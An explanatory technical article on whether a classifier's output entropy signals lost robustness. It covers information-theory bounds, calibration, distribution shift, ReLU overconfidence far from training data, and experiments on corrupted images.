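# Conditional Entropy as a Signal of Model Robustness

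## What is conditional entropy, and what does a classifier's output entropy measure?

In information theory, conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about one variable remains, on average, after one learns the value of another. In machine learning, the two variables are usually an input X, such as a photograph, and its label Y, such as "dog", and the conditional entropy is written H(Y|X). The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public database of ways to assess AI systems, lists H(Y|X) as a metric of robustness, a model's ability to keep working when its inputs change. According to the entry, "increases in conditional entropy under perturbation or new-test distributions indicate degraded predictive certainty". Such a rise can signal that the data have shifted, that the inputs come from a different distribution than the training data (out-of-distribution,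 or OOD, inputs), or that the model is brittle, meaning prone to errors after changes that don't affect the correct label.

The entry cites no evidence for this claim. Its description of the metric repeats, word for word, the abstract of *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* by Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007), a paper on anonymous communication, and the linked use case is a survey of privacy metrics. The catalogue has a disclaimer that its metrics are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD", although the OECD writes elsewhere on the site that its Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy. The claim therefore has no particular authority, but it is a common idea and can be tested.

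The uncertainty of a model's outputs given its inputs is a different quantity from the uncertainty of the true labels, and the outputs can be much more certain than the labels warrant. The entry conflates the two when it describes H(Y|X) as how uncertain "a model's outputs (or true labels) are given inputs".

### Entropy for one input, and on average

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced the measure. For a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1, the entropy in bits is

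H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin has 1 bit. K equally likely labels have log₂ K bits, the maximum for that many labels: 3.32 bits for ten, 9.97 for a thousand. (Much machine-learning code uses natural logarithms instead and gives the result in nats; one nat is 1.44 bits.)

Conditional entropy is an average of such numbers. For each possible input x, take the entropy of the label given that x, and weight it by how often x turns up:

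H(Y|X) = Σₓ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

Conditional entropy is an average over possible observations, so it can be lower than the original entropy even when one of those observations increases uncertainty. For example, if 90% of the emails reaching an office are legitimate and 10% are spam, the uncertainty about the next email is the entropy of (0.9, 0.1), or 0.47 bits. Say 20% of emails contain a link and half of those are spam, while emails without a link are always legitimate. Seeing a link changes the probabilities to (0.5, 0.5) and raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. If there is no link, the probabilities are (1, 0) and the entropy is 0. The conditional entropy is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 bits, which is less than the original 0.47.

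TU Berlin's *Joint Entropy and Conditional Entropy* gives the theorem that H(Y|X) never exceeds H(Y), the uncertainty before seeing the input. The theorem covers only the average, and Diaz and colleagues wrote their paper because other researchers had applied it to single observations. In their example, an eavesdropper wants to know which of five contacts received a message from Alice, and her habits alone leave 1.78 bits of uncertainty. The eavesdropper then watches the relay that forwards her mail. The relay usually forwards messages promptly, but the first few go to people she seldom writes to. The two clues favor different contacts, so the uncertainty rises to 2.3 bits. Diaz and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty in one concrete case is not H(Y|X). High entropy on a single input therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a problem with a classifier, since the input may be ambiguous.

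### From raw scores to a spread of probabilities

A neural-network classifier first computes one raw score per label, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of (2, 1, 0) into probabilities of roughly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The entropy of these probabilities, the model's *predictive entropy* for the input, is 1.20 bits. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) keeps the labels in the same order but cuts the entropy to 0.64 bits. Two networks can therefore assign the same label to every image and still differ widely in entropy, because one produces larger differences between its logits. Softmax probabilities must also add up to 1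 over the available labels. If a network has labels only for cats and dogs, it can indicate that a photograph of a teapot is neither only by spreading its probability across both labels, and nothing forces it to do that.

Many studies use *confidence*, the largest of the probabilities, in place of entropy. With two labels, both measures rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order, but with three or more they can disagree. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits, so the second output is less certain by entropy (softmax never gives an exact zero, so the 0 stands for a negligible probability). The second output is more certain by *logit margin*, the gap between the two highest logits. This gap equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities, which is 0.41 for the first output and 1.10 for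 the second. Both rankings are valid, because entropy depends on all the probabilities, whereas the margin measures how close the model came to giving a different label.

### The data's entropy and the model's

The true H(Y|X) is a property of the data. If a blurred photograph could equally well show a wolf or a husky, that uncertainty exists whether or not anyone trains a classifier. The model's mean predictive entropy instead measures the uncertainty in the model's own outputs. It is useful in practice because an engineer can compute it without labels, by running the model on new inputs and averaging the entropies of the outputs.

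What connects the two is the loss that classifiers usually minimise in training, the cross-entropy or log loss. This is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Take one input whose true label probabilities are p and for which the model outputs q. The expected loss is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ log pᵢ splits this into the entropy of p and a remainder, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model. The divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) sets out this split for classifiers. Averaged over inputs, it becomes

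expected log loss = H(Y|X) + mean KL divergence from truth to model

The model's own entropy appears nowhere in this equation. Consider a single input whose true label probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), and four models (all figures in bits, rounded):

| Model's output | Model's entropy | True entropy | KL divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
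| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.54 | 3.00 |

Any difference between the model's distribution and the true one raises the loss, but the model's entropy can be below, above, or equal to the true value. In the last row, the model swaps the probabilities of the two labels, and its entropy still equals the true value. Training pushes the divergence down on inputs like those in the training set, which tends to bring the model's entropy closer to the true value on those inputs. Training does not push the divergence down on other kinds of input, where a trained network's entropy can even fall as its errors grow.

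Some papers also use the term "conditional entropy" for the loss itself. *A Bayesian Network Classifier that Combines a Finite Mixture Model* (2013) uses "empirical conditional entropy" for the average log loss on test data. This loss is, in expectation, an upper bound on the true H(Y|X), and computing it requires labels, so it can't replace either H(Y|X) or the classifier's output entropy.

For most datasets, the true label probabilities are unknown, so nobody can check whether a model's entropy is too high or too low. CIFAR-10H is a partial exception. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 people online sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, and the spread of answers for each image gives an estimate of its true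 label distribution. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compares several models with these human labels. A single network's mean entropy was 0.069 lower than that of the human labels (presumably in nats), and 0.156 lower on the 5,607 images over which people disagreed at all. The network's entropy was also only weakly correlated with human disagreement across images, with a correlation of 0.28.

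An *ensemble* of five networks, trained separately for the same task and with their predictions averaged, reduced the overall shortfall to 0.025. The paper's own method, which averages over many altered copies of one trained network, overshot by 0.024. Errors therefore occur in both directions in practice, at least against this benchmark. The benchmark itself counts careless clicks as ambiguity, because Peterson and colleagues asked people to answer as quickly and accurately as they could.

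### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. It is over-confident if its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy, and under-confident if its mean confidence is lower. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found image networks of the ResNet generation to be over-confident, and shows that some newer designs are under-confident on familiar data. One of these, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, the standard large benchmark of photographs. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into groups by confidence, was 0.094. If ConvNeXt was under-confident in every group, its mean confidence was near 77%. An engineer who used an older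 network to decide what counts as high entropy would therefore misjudge ConvNeXt.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call a text generator entropy-calibrated when its entropy equals its log loss. A model is over-confident if its entropy is lower than its log loss and under-confident if it is higher. Anyone with labelled data can make the same comparison for a classifier. If a classifier's entire list of probabilities is calibrated, its mean entropy equals its expected log loss, which is never below H(Y|X). A mean entropy below the true H(Y|X) therefore proves miscalibration. Calibration of the top label alone does not guarantee that entropy matches loss. A model that outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) where the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is right 60% of the time at 60% confidence, but its entropy is still too low.

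A calibrated model's output entropy can still be far above H(Y|X). *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of input, where the chance of a positive label is 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other. A model that ignores the input and always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of all labels are positive. Its output entropy is 1 bit, while the true H(Y|X) is 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is information about the label that the input contains but the model doesn't use, and adjusting the model's probabilities afterward cannot recover it.

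### Kinds of shift, and how to score a detector

Three kinds of change in the data matter for the OECD's claim, and entropy relates differently to each. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained only on daytime images that then has to work at night. Even the true H(Y|X) can rise here, without any fault in the model, because it is an average over inputs and a larger share of the new inputs may be ambiguous.

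A *semantic shift* introduces inputs whose true class is not in the training set. For example, a car built for Europe might encounter a Chinese road sign with no European counterpart. The softmax then spreads its probabilities over classes that don't include the correct one.

In a *concept shift* the relation between input and label changes, as when an authority redefines a category. If the inputs themselves stay the same, so do the model's outputs, and its mean entropy cannot move at all, however many of its answers have become wrong. (Usage varies: *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) puts new classes under "Concept/Semantic-shift", and Hodge and colleagues count concept shift as a form of semantic shift.)

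Researchers often use the *AUROC* to measure how well entropy picks out unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. It is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* tested networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, on pictures of house numbers. With predictive entropy as the score, a single network reached an AUROC of 0.798, meaning the house number had higher entropy than the CIFAR-100 photograph in about four out of five pairs.

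The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a working system needs a single threshold. *FPR@95* sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and reports the share of OOD inputs that also pass. If 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs fall under the entropy limit and so do 400 of 1,000 house numbers, the FPR@95 is 40%. Hodge and colleagues recommend that safety requirements for a detector specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, because "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no specific target.

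Both numbers depend on what counts as a hit. If a network labels a blurred photograph of a dog "dog" but its output has high entropy, that entropy is a success for someone trying to detect a shift in the data and a false alarm for someone trying to catch the network's mistakes. For someone measuring brittleness, the photograph is, if anything, evidence of robustness, since the blur did not change the network's answer.

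## Why should output entropy rise when inputs change, and when does theory say it will not?

The usual argument for treating entropy as a warning combines two theorems of information theory with the assumption that the model's probabilities stay calibrated after the inputs change. The theorems are about the data and hold for any classifier, but the assumption causes most of the argument's problems.

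### Why degraded inputs are harder to label

Take a photograph X with label Y, and let a cheap lens blur it into X′. If the blur depends on the photograph alone, then Y, X and X′ form a Markov chain, Y → X → X′, meaning that someone who already has X learns nothing more about Y from X′. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the data processing inequality for such chains:

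I(Y; X′) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the mutual information, the amount of uncertainty about the label that the input removes. Blurring doesn't change how common each label is, so H(Y) stays the same and the inequality becomes H(Y|X′) ≥ H(Y|X). Degrading an input therefore can't lower the true conditional entropy, and a reversible change leaves it the same. For example, halving every pixel value loses no information (rounding aside), because doubling the values restores the original image.

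The inequality relies on the damage depending on the photograph alone. Suppose a hospital's oldest and noisiest scanner is in the ward with the sickest patients. The noise is then a clue to the diagnosis, the chain no longer holds, and H(Y|X′) may be lower than H(Y|X). The inequality also compares the same inputs before and after damage, so it doesn't cover a move to a new population, whose inputs may well be less ambiguous. It therefore supports the OECD catalogue's claim about perturbations, but not its claim about new test distributions.

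Fano's inequality connects this entropy to errors. Let P be the probability that a classifier's guess is wrong and K the number of labels. Then

H(Y|X′) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(K − 1)

where H₂(P) is the entropy of the pair (P, 1 − P). Scarlett and Cevher's explanation is that someone who knows the guess can find the label in two steps. Asking whether the guess is right resolves H₂(P) bits. Only if it is wrong, which happens a fraction P of the time, do the other K − 1 labels come into play, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. (Their version has the entropy given the guess on the left. The guess is computed from the input, so by data processing the entropy given the input can't be larger.)

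With ten labels, a true conditional entropy H(Y|X′) of 1 bit means that every classifier errs at least 13.5% of the time, and 2 bits means at least 34%. A bad classifier can err far more often at the same entropy.

If the model's full list of probabilities stays calibrated on the blurred photographs, its mean entropy can't be below H(Y|X′). So if its mean entropy matched the true conditional entropy before the blur, it must rise to at least the new, higher value afterward.

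### A frozen model can report the opposite

Engineers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends, so the model applies the same function to every input, even after the inputs change. Its calibration was fitted only to the old inputs.

The argument fails in a one-dimensional example. Two classes, A and B, are equally common, and the input is a single number x. Class A's inputs are normally distributed with mean −1 and class B's with mean +1, both with variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of B given x are (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x. A model with the logit 2x therefore gives B its exact probability, 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The model is perfectly calibrated, and no classifier can do better on these inputs.

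Now add independent noise, so that each class has variance 4. The correct log-odds shrink to x/2, but the frozen model still computes 2x. At x = 3 it gives B a probability of 99.8%, where the correct figure is 82%. Alternatively, leave out the noise and halve every input. Numerical integration gives these results (entropies and loss in bits):

| Inputs | Accuracy | Mean confidence | True H(Y\|X) | Model's mean entropy | Expected log loss |
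|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, variance 1 | 84% | 84% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Noise added, variance 4 | 69% | 88% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 1.34 |
| Original, halved | 84% | 74% | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

With the noise, accuracy falls by 15 points and the true uncertainty rises, as the data processing inequality requires. Yet the model's entropy falls by a quarter. Its labels are still the best available, since the sign of x remains the right basis for choosing them, and its 31% error rate isn't far above Fano's lower bound of 27%. But its probabilities are so far off that its expected log loss is 1.34 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would incur by answering 50–50 every time.

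Halving the inputs, by contrast, raises entropy by half, even though it loses no information and changes no labels. An engineer who monitored only entropy would investigate this harmless change and ignore the damaging one.

This happens because the model's entropy depends only on how far x lies from the boundary at zero. Noise spreads the inputs outward, where entropy is lower, and halving moves them inward, where it is higher. More noise makes the problem worse, and at variance 100 the accuracy is 54%, close to chance, and the true H(Y|X) is 0.99 bits, while the model's mean entropy is 0.09 bits. Retraining on the noisy inputs would fix this by teaching the model the new log-odds, but someone would first have to know that the inputs had changed.

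### Certainty far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common class of neural networks behaves like the toy model with a single weight when inputs are far from the training data. The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, which are units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, or from the "leaky" variant, which shrinks negative numbers. These networks can have fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling. Multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α makes the network's confidence in some one class tend to 1, so its entropy tends to 0.

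The proof starts from the fact that such a network is piecewise affine. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on/off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. A ray from the origin through x must therefore eventually stay in one region.

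In that last region, the logit of class k at the point αx is

α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ pulls ahead of the others at a steady rate, and softmax turns a steadily growing gap into near certainty very fast. If the leading logit gains 0.1 on its only rival for each unit of α, then (ignoring the constants) the confidence is 73% at α = 10, 99.3% at α = 50 and 99.995% at α = 100.

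The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical slopes v_k in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless the network's output is constant. "Almost" excludes only directions in which two classes tie exactly for the lead, and these have zero probability. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard way of softening probabilities after training, doesn't help, because a larger α undoes it.

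Not every classifier has this flaw. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training point x_l, and each term dies away with distance. Far from all training points every logit is close to zero, so the probabilities approach 1/K each and the entropy approaches its maximum. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. To bring every probability within ε of 1/K, the squared distance to the nearest training point must be at least

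(1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough. For this type of network, the intuition behind entropy monitoring is a theorem.

### Images can't go to infinity

The theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images. They measured how much random noise images had to be scaled up before an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN house numbers. When they clipped the scaled values to between 0 and 1, all four networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

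These results bring the theorem closer to practice than the caveat suggests, though the images are unusual. If the original noise is uniform, scaling by 8.1 and clipping sets about seven in eight pixel values to the maximum. The result is a nearly white image that a badly overexposed camera could perhaps produce, but that a benchmark of natural photographs wouldn't contain.

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Half of each batch consisted of ordinary labelled images and the other half of noise images, with a penalty on the network's confidence in its top class for the noise. In the stronger version, which they call ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), the program first searches near each noise image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, for the variant that makes the network most confident, and penalises that one. The results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 were:

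| Test images | Mean confidence, ordinary | Mean confidence, ACET | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.948 | – | – |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.858 |

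The AUROC here uses confidence as the score. The ordinary network's 0.035 on worst-case noise means that it nearly always assigned more confidence to the noise than to a real CIFAR-10 photograph. ACET corrected this without reducing accuracy, with a test error of 8.44% against 8.87% for ordinary training. The improvement also extended to images of house numbers, which were not in the network's training data.

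ACET did not help on CIFAR-100 or the classroom images. Both consist of natural photographs like the training images, and a penalty on noise evidently has little effect on how the network treats them. The theorem also still applies, since the modified networks are still ReLU networks. The scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

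### One bad feature, and many models

In a table of measurements, a single value can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand because someone entered it in the wrong unit. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the theorem from scaling a whole input to scaling a single feature. They assume that every logit changes with that feature in the outermost region. The network's output then approaches a fixed distribution as the feature grows. If no two logits change at the same rate, the probability of one class again approaches 1.

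Ulmer and Cinà also proved that averaging the predictions of several networks doesn't remove the problem. The entropy of the averaged prediction still converges to a constant, both for an ensemble and for repeated runs of one network with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Mutual information, a measure of disagreement among the models, also converges to a constant.

The constant needn't be zero, however. If three of five networks become certain of A and the other two become certain of B, the average is (0.6, 0.4) and the entropy stays at 0.97 bits however much farther the input moves. An ensemble's entropy therefore signals an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to disagree about it. In experiments on two interlocking crescents of points, Ulmer and Cinà found large, unbounded regions of constant certainty for most methods, but less so for an ensemble trained to encourage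 differences among its members. They left open whether the proof extends to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many language models use.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) argues that overconfidence arises mainly because standard training relies on a single best set of weights. A Bayesian network averages over many plausible sets. As an input moves away from the training data, the average logit grows, but so does the spread among the plausible logits, because the input multiplies any uncertainty about a weight. With two classes, these effects offset each other and confidence levels off below 1. That limit may still be high, and the follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), points out that it isn't necessarily the 50% that would reflect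 total ignorance.

Other researchers changed the architecture. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) joins the classifier to a second network that estimates whether an input is familiar, and proves that the joint confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024), Rashid, Hacker and colleagues add a class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's last-layer features, while the ordinary logits are linear in those features, so it always exceeds them far enough from the training data.

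Rashid and colleagues tested this on random noise multiplied by 10,000. On five datasets, ordinary networks had an FPR@95 between 99.4% and 100%, while networks with the extra class had 0%. Outlier exposure is a popular method that trains a network to spread its probability evenly on a large collection of unrelated images. It did little better than ordinary training on four of the five datasets, because what a network learns from nearby examples doesn't necessarily hold for distant inputs.

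Even with the extra class, the entropy over the full list of labels goes to zero far from the data, because the ReLU network puts nearly all its probability on "unfamiliar". That prediction is sensible, but a monitor that uses only entropy would not detect that the input is unfamiliar.

Rashid and colleagues also note that in networks with layer normalization, a standard component of transformers (the architecture behind most language models), no amount of scaling the input can push confidence all the way to 1. Layer normalization rescales the activations for each input to a fixed size, which bounds the logits after it. Batch normalization, which is common in image networks, uses scales fixed during training, so it does not bound the logits.

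A bounded logit can still be large, so this rules out only the extreme case. But normalization seems to affect certainty on ordinary inputs too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that versions of the language model GPT-2 became markedly over-confident when layer normalization was removed. Their expected calibration error rose to 0.034 from a baseline that was probably 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020). The paper links the change to a few "confidence neurons" that raise or lower all logits together. Shifting every logit equally doesn't change the softmax output, so these neurons depend on normalization to have much effect.

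### Why entropy often rises anyway

Entropy is useful on unfamiliar inputs, although the theory alone suggests it would be close to useless. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that plain softmax confidence or entropy scores an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common tests with unfamiliar images, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They think low-dimensional pictures have misled people, because with one or two input dimensions the obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training example. That is the one operation the theorem covers, and unfamiliar photographs aren't magnified versions of familiar ones.

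Their alternative account looks at the last layer. A logit equals the length of the feature vector, times the length of the class's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. A deep network works as a filter that responds strongly to the patterns that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image contains few of these patterns, or contains them in odd combinations, so its feature vector tends to be short and to point in no class's direction. Assuming evenly spaced classes, Pearce and colleagues reduce this to a formula for confidence:

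1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−r(1/(K − 1) + c)))

where r is the length of the feature vector and c is its cosine with the nearest class. With ten classes, r = 10 and c = 0.95, the confidence is 99.98%. Halving r brings it to 96%, and lowering c to 0.4 as well brings it to 59%.

To test the filtering idea, they trained a network on black-and-white digits of 9 × 9 pixels and fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that made it most confident all had digit-like features. In another experiment, entropy had a mean AUROC of 88.4% across five image datasets, and they measured what caused the shortfall. They attribute 4.2 of the missing points to ambiguous training images and to unfamiliar images that land in regions of high confidence. They attribute the other 7.4 points to *feature overlap*, where the network maps a familiar and an unfamiliar image to the same features. No score computed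 from the last layer can separate those two images, however it treats distance. On this evidence, the runaway certainty described by the theorem does occur, but it is a smaller problem than feature overlap on ordinary benchmarks.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose as a general rule that a network's output drifts toward the best answer it could give without seeing the input as inputs become less familiar. For a classifier, that answer gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. They measured the KL divergence between predictions and these frequencies on image and text datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches and product reviews. The more easily a small model could tell the new data from the training data, the closer the predictions generally came to the label frequencies.

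The mechanism resembles the one Pearce and colleagues describe. Unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the weights of the later layers, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant bias terms determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that these terms alone give roughly the label frequencies.

This result is compatible with Hein's theorem, although both proofs concern ReLU networks, because they cover different inputs. Kang and colleagues prove their result for inputs of length at most 1, while Hein and colleagues let the length grow without limit. In the simplest networks that Kang and colleagues analyse, which have no bias terms, multiplying an input by α multiplies the output by α, so even if an unfamiliar input starts with a weak signal, enough magnification will always make it strong. Whether entropy rises or falls therefore depends on whether a given change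 does more to weaken the patterns that the network responds to or to amplify what is left of them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say when, or how far, one can rely on the drift, and they found that it fails for adversarial inputs.

Even where the drift occurs, it raises entropy only if the label frequencies are spread out. With ten equally common classes, their entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten classes and so a clear warning. But a screening model might be trained on scans of which 95% are healthy. If it falls back on the label frequencies for a scan unlike any it has seen, its output is (0.95, 0.05), which labels the scan "healthy" with an entropy of only 0.29 bits.

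## Does entropy track falling accuracy as inputs are corrupted?

In theory, entropy can rise or fall as inputs deteriorate, so the question requires experiments. Researchers usually damage labelled images in steps and record a network's accuracy and output probabilities at each step. The results can answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether mean entropy rises as accuracy falls. An engineer who uses entropy to detect a fogged camera lens needs this to be true. The second is whether, among equally damaged images, the network misclassifies those with high entropy more often. A hospital needs this to be true if it uses entropy to choose which scans to send to a radiologist.

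Mean entropy can fail to track accuracy even when entropy still ranks individual inputs by their chance of error, and the reverse can also happen. In the earlier example with two normally distributed classes, noise cut accuracy by 15 points while mean entropy fell. Yet entropy was still higher near the boundary, where the model was wrong about half the time, than at x = 3, where it was wrong only 18% of the time. If heavy blur drove a network to the same evenly spread output for every image, mean entropy would rise with the error rate, but every image would have the same entropy, so entropy couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

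### People and networks on the same distorted photographs

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues compared people with three image networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They used twelve kinds of distortion, including noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and "eidolons", which are pictures that a program has partly scrambled. Most kinds came in seven or eight strengths. In 82,880 trials, people saw an image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The networks gave probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the researchers added these up within each category to get an answer. People were more accurate than the networks on nearly all the distortions.

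The three networks' mean entropy over the 1,000 classes roughly increased with the strength of the distortion in every experiment. But at some of the higher levels of uniform noise and eidolon distortion, entropy fell again for all three. ResNet-152's entropy also fell under strong blur, and it was lower than the other two networks' throughout. Because of these drops, the same mean entropy can correspond to two very different levels of distortion, and entropy alone can't distinguish them.

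The networks became more certain because they chose a few classes too often. ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy image "bottle", and it favoured "dog" and "bird" when the distortion scrambled the image's phases (the positions of its wave components). Geirhos and colleagues measured this with a second entropy, that of the *answers* across the whole test set. With 16 equally common categories, it is 4 bits if a network uses them all equally often and 0 if it always gives the same answer. As the images got worse, the networks' answer entropy fell, while people's answers stayed roughly evenly spread.

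Answer entropy and predictive entropy are easy to confuse, and they can move in opposite directions. For example, a network that gives "bottle" a probability of 7% and every other category slightly less, on every image, has an answer entropy of 0 and a predictive entropy of almost 4 bits. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer scientific questions about images, counts a fall in answer entropy under corruption as one sign of lost robustness, which is the opposite of the OECD catalogue's rule. Answer entropy can be calculated from the answers alone, so it works for models whose probabilities are not public. However, it needs a suitable test set, because if most of the images really do show bottles, a good classifier will have low answer entropy too.

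Training on distorted images prevented the collapse but did not guarantee accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on a distortion, the entropy of the networks' answers stayed close to 4 bits, even at noise levels where accuracy was low. These networks beat people on the distortions in their training data. But networks trained on all but one kind of noise correctly classified only 11% to 14% of images with the kind left out, compared with 6% for guessing. A network trained on that kind of noise scored above 70%.

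### Confidence falls, but too slowly

The standard reference on the subject is a large comparison by Google researchers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, wrote that a model's accuracy will naturally degrade on shifted data, and that ideally its entropy would rise at the same time, so that it stays calibrated. They tested this on several kinds of data:

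- handwritten digits from MNIST, rotated or moved sideways by growing amounts
- CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 types of corruption at five intensities each, which makes 80 damaged versions of each test set
- posts from online newsgroups, with posts from other newsgroups as the shifted data
- 37 million online advertisements, in which they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values
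- DNA sequences from bacteria.

The simplest method Ovadia and colleagues tested was an ordinary network's softmax output. Another, temperature scaling, adjusts that output after training. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over samples from it. Finally, they tested versions that need less computation because they apply dropout or SVI only to the last layer, and ensembles of ten networks.

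The table gives the expected calibration error over the corrupted versions of each image set. The median shows the error under typical corruption. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile, so that column better reflects the bad cases.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
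| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse for every method as the shift grew. Good calibration on clean data didn't usually carry over to shifted data.

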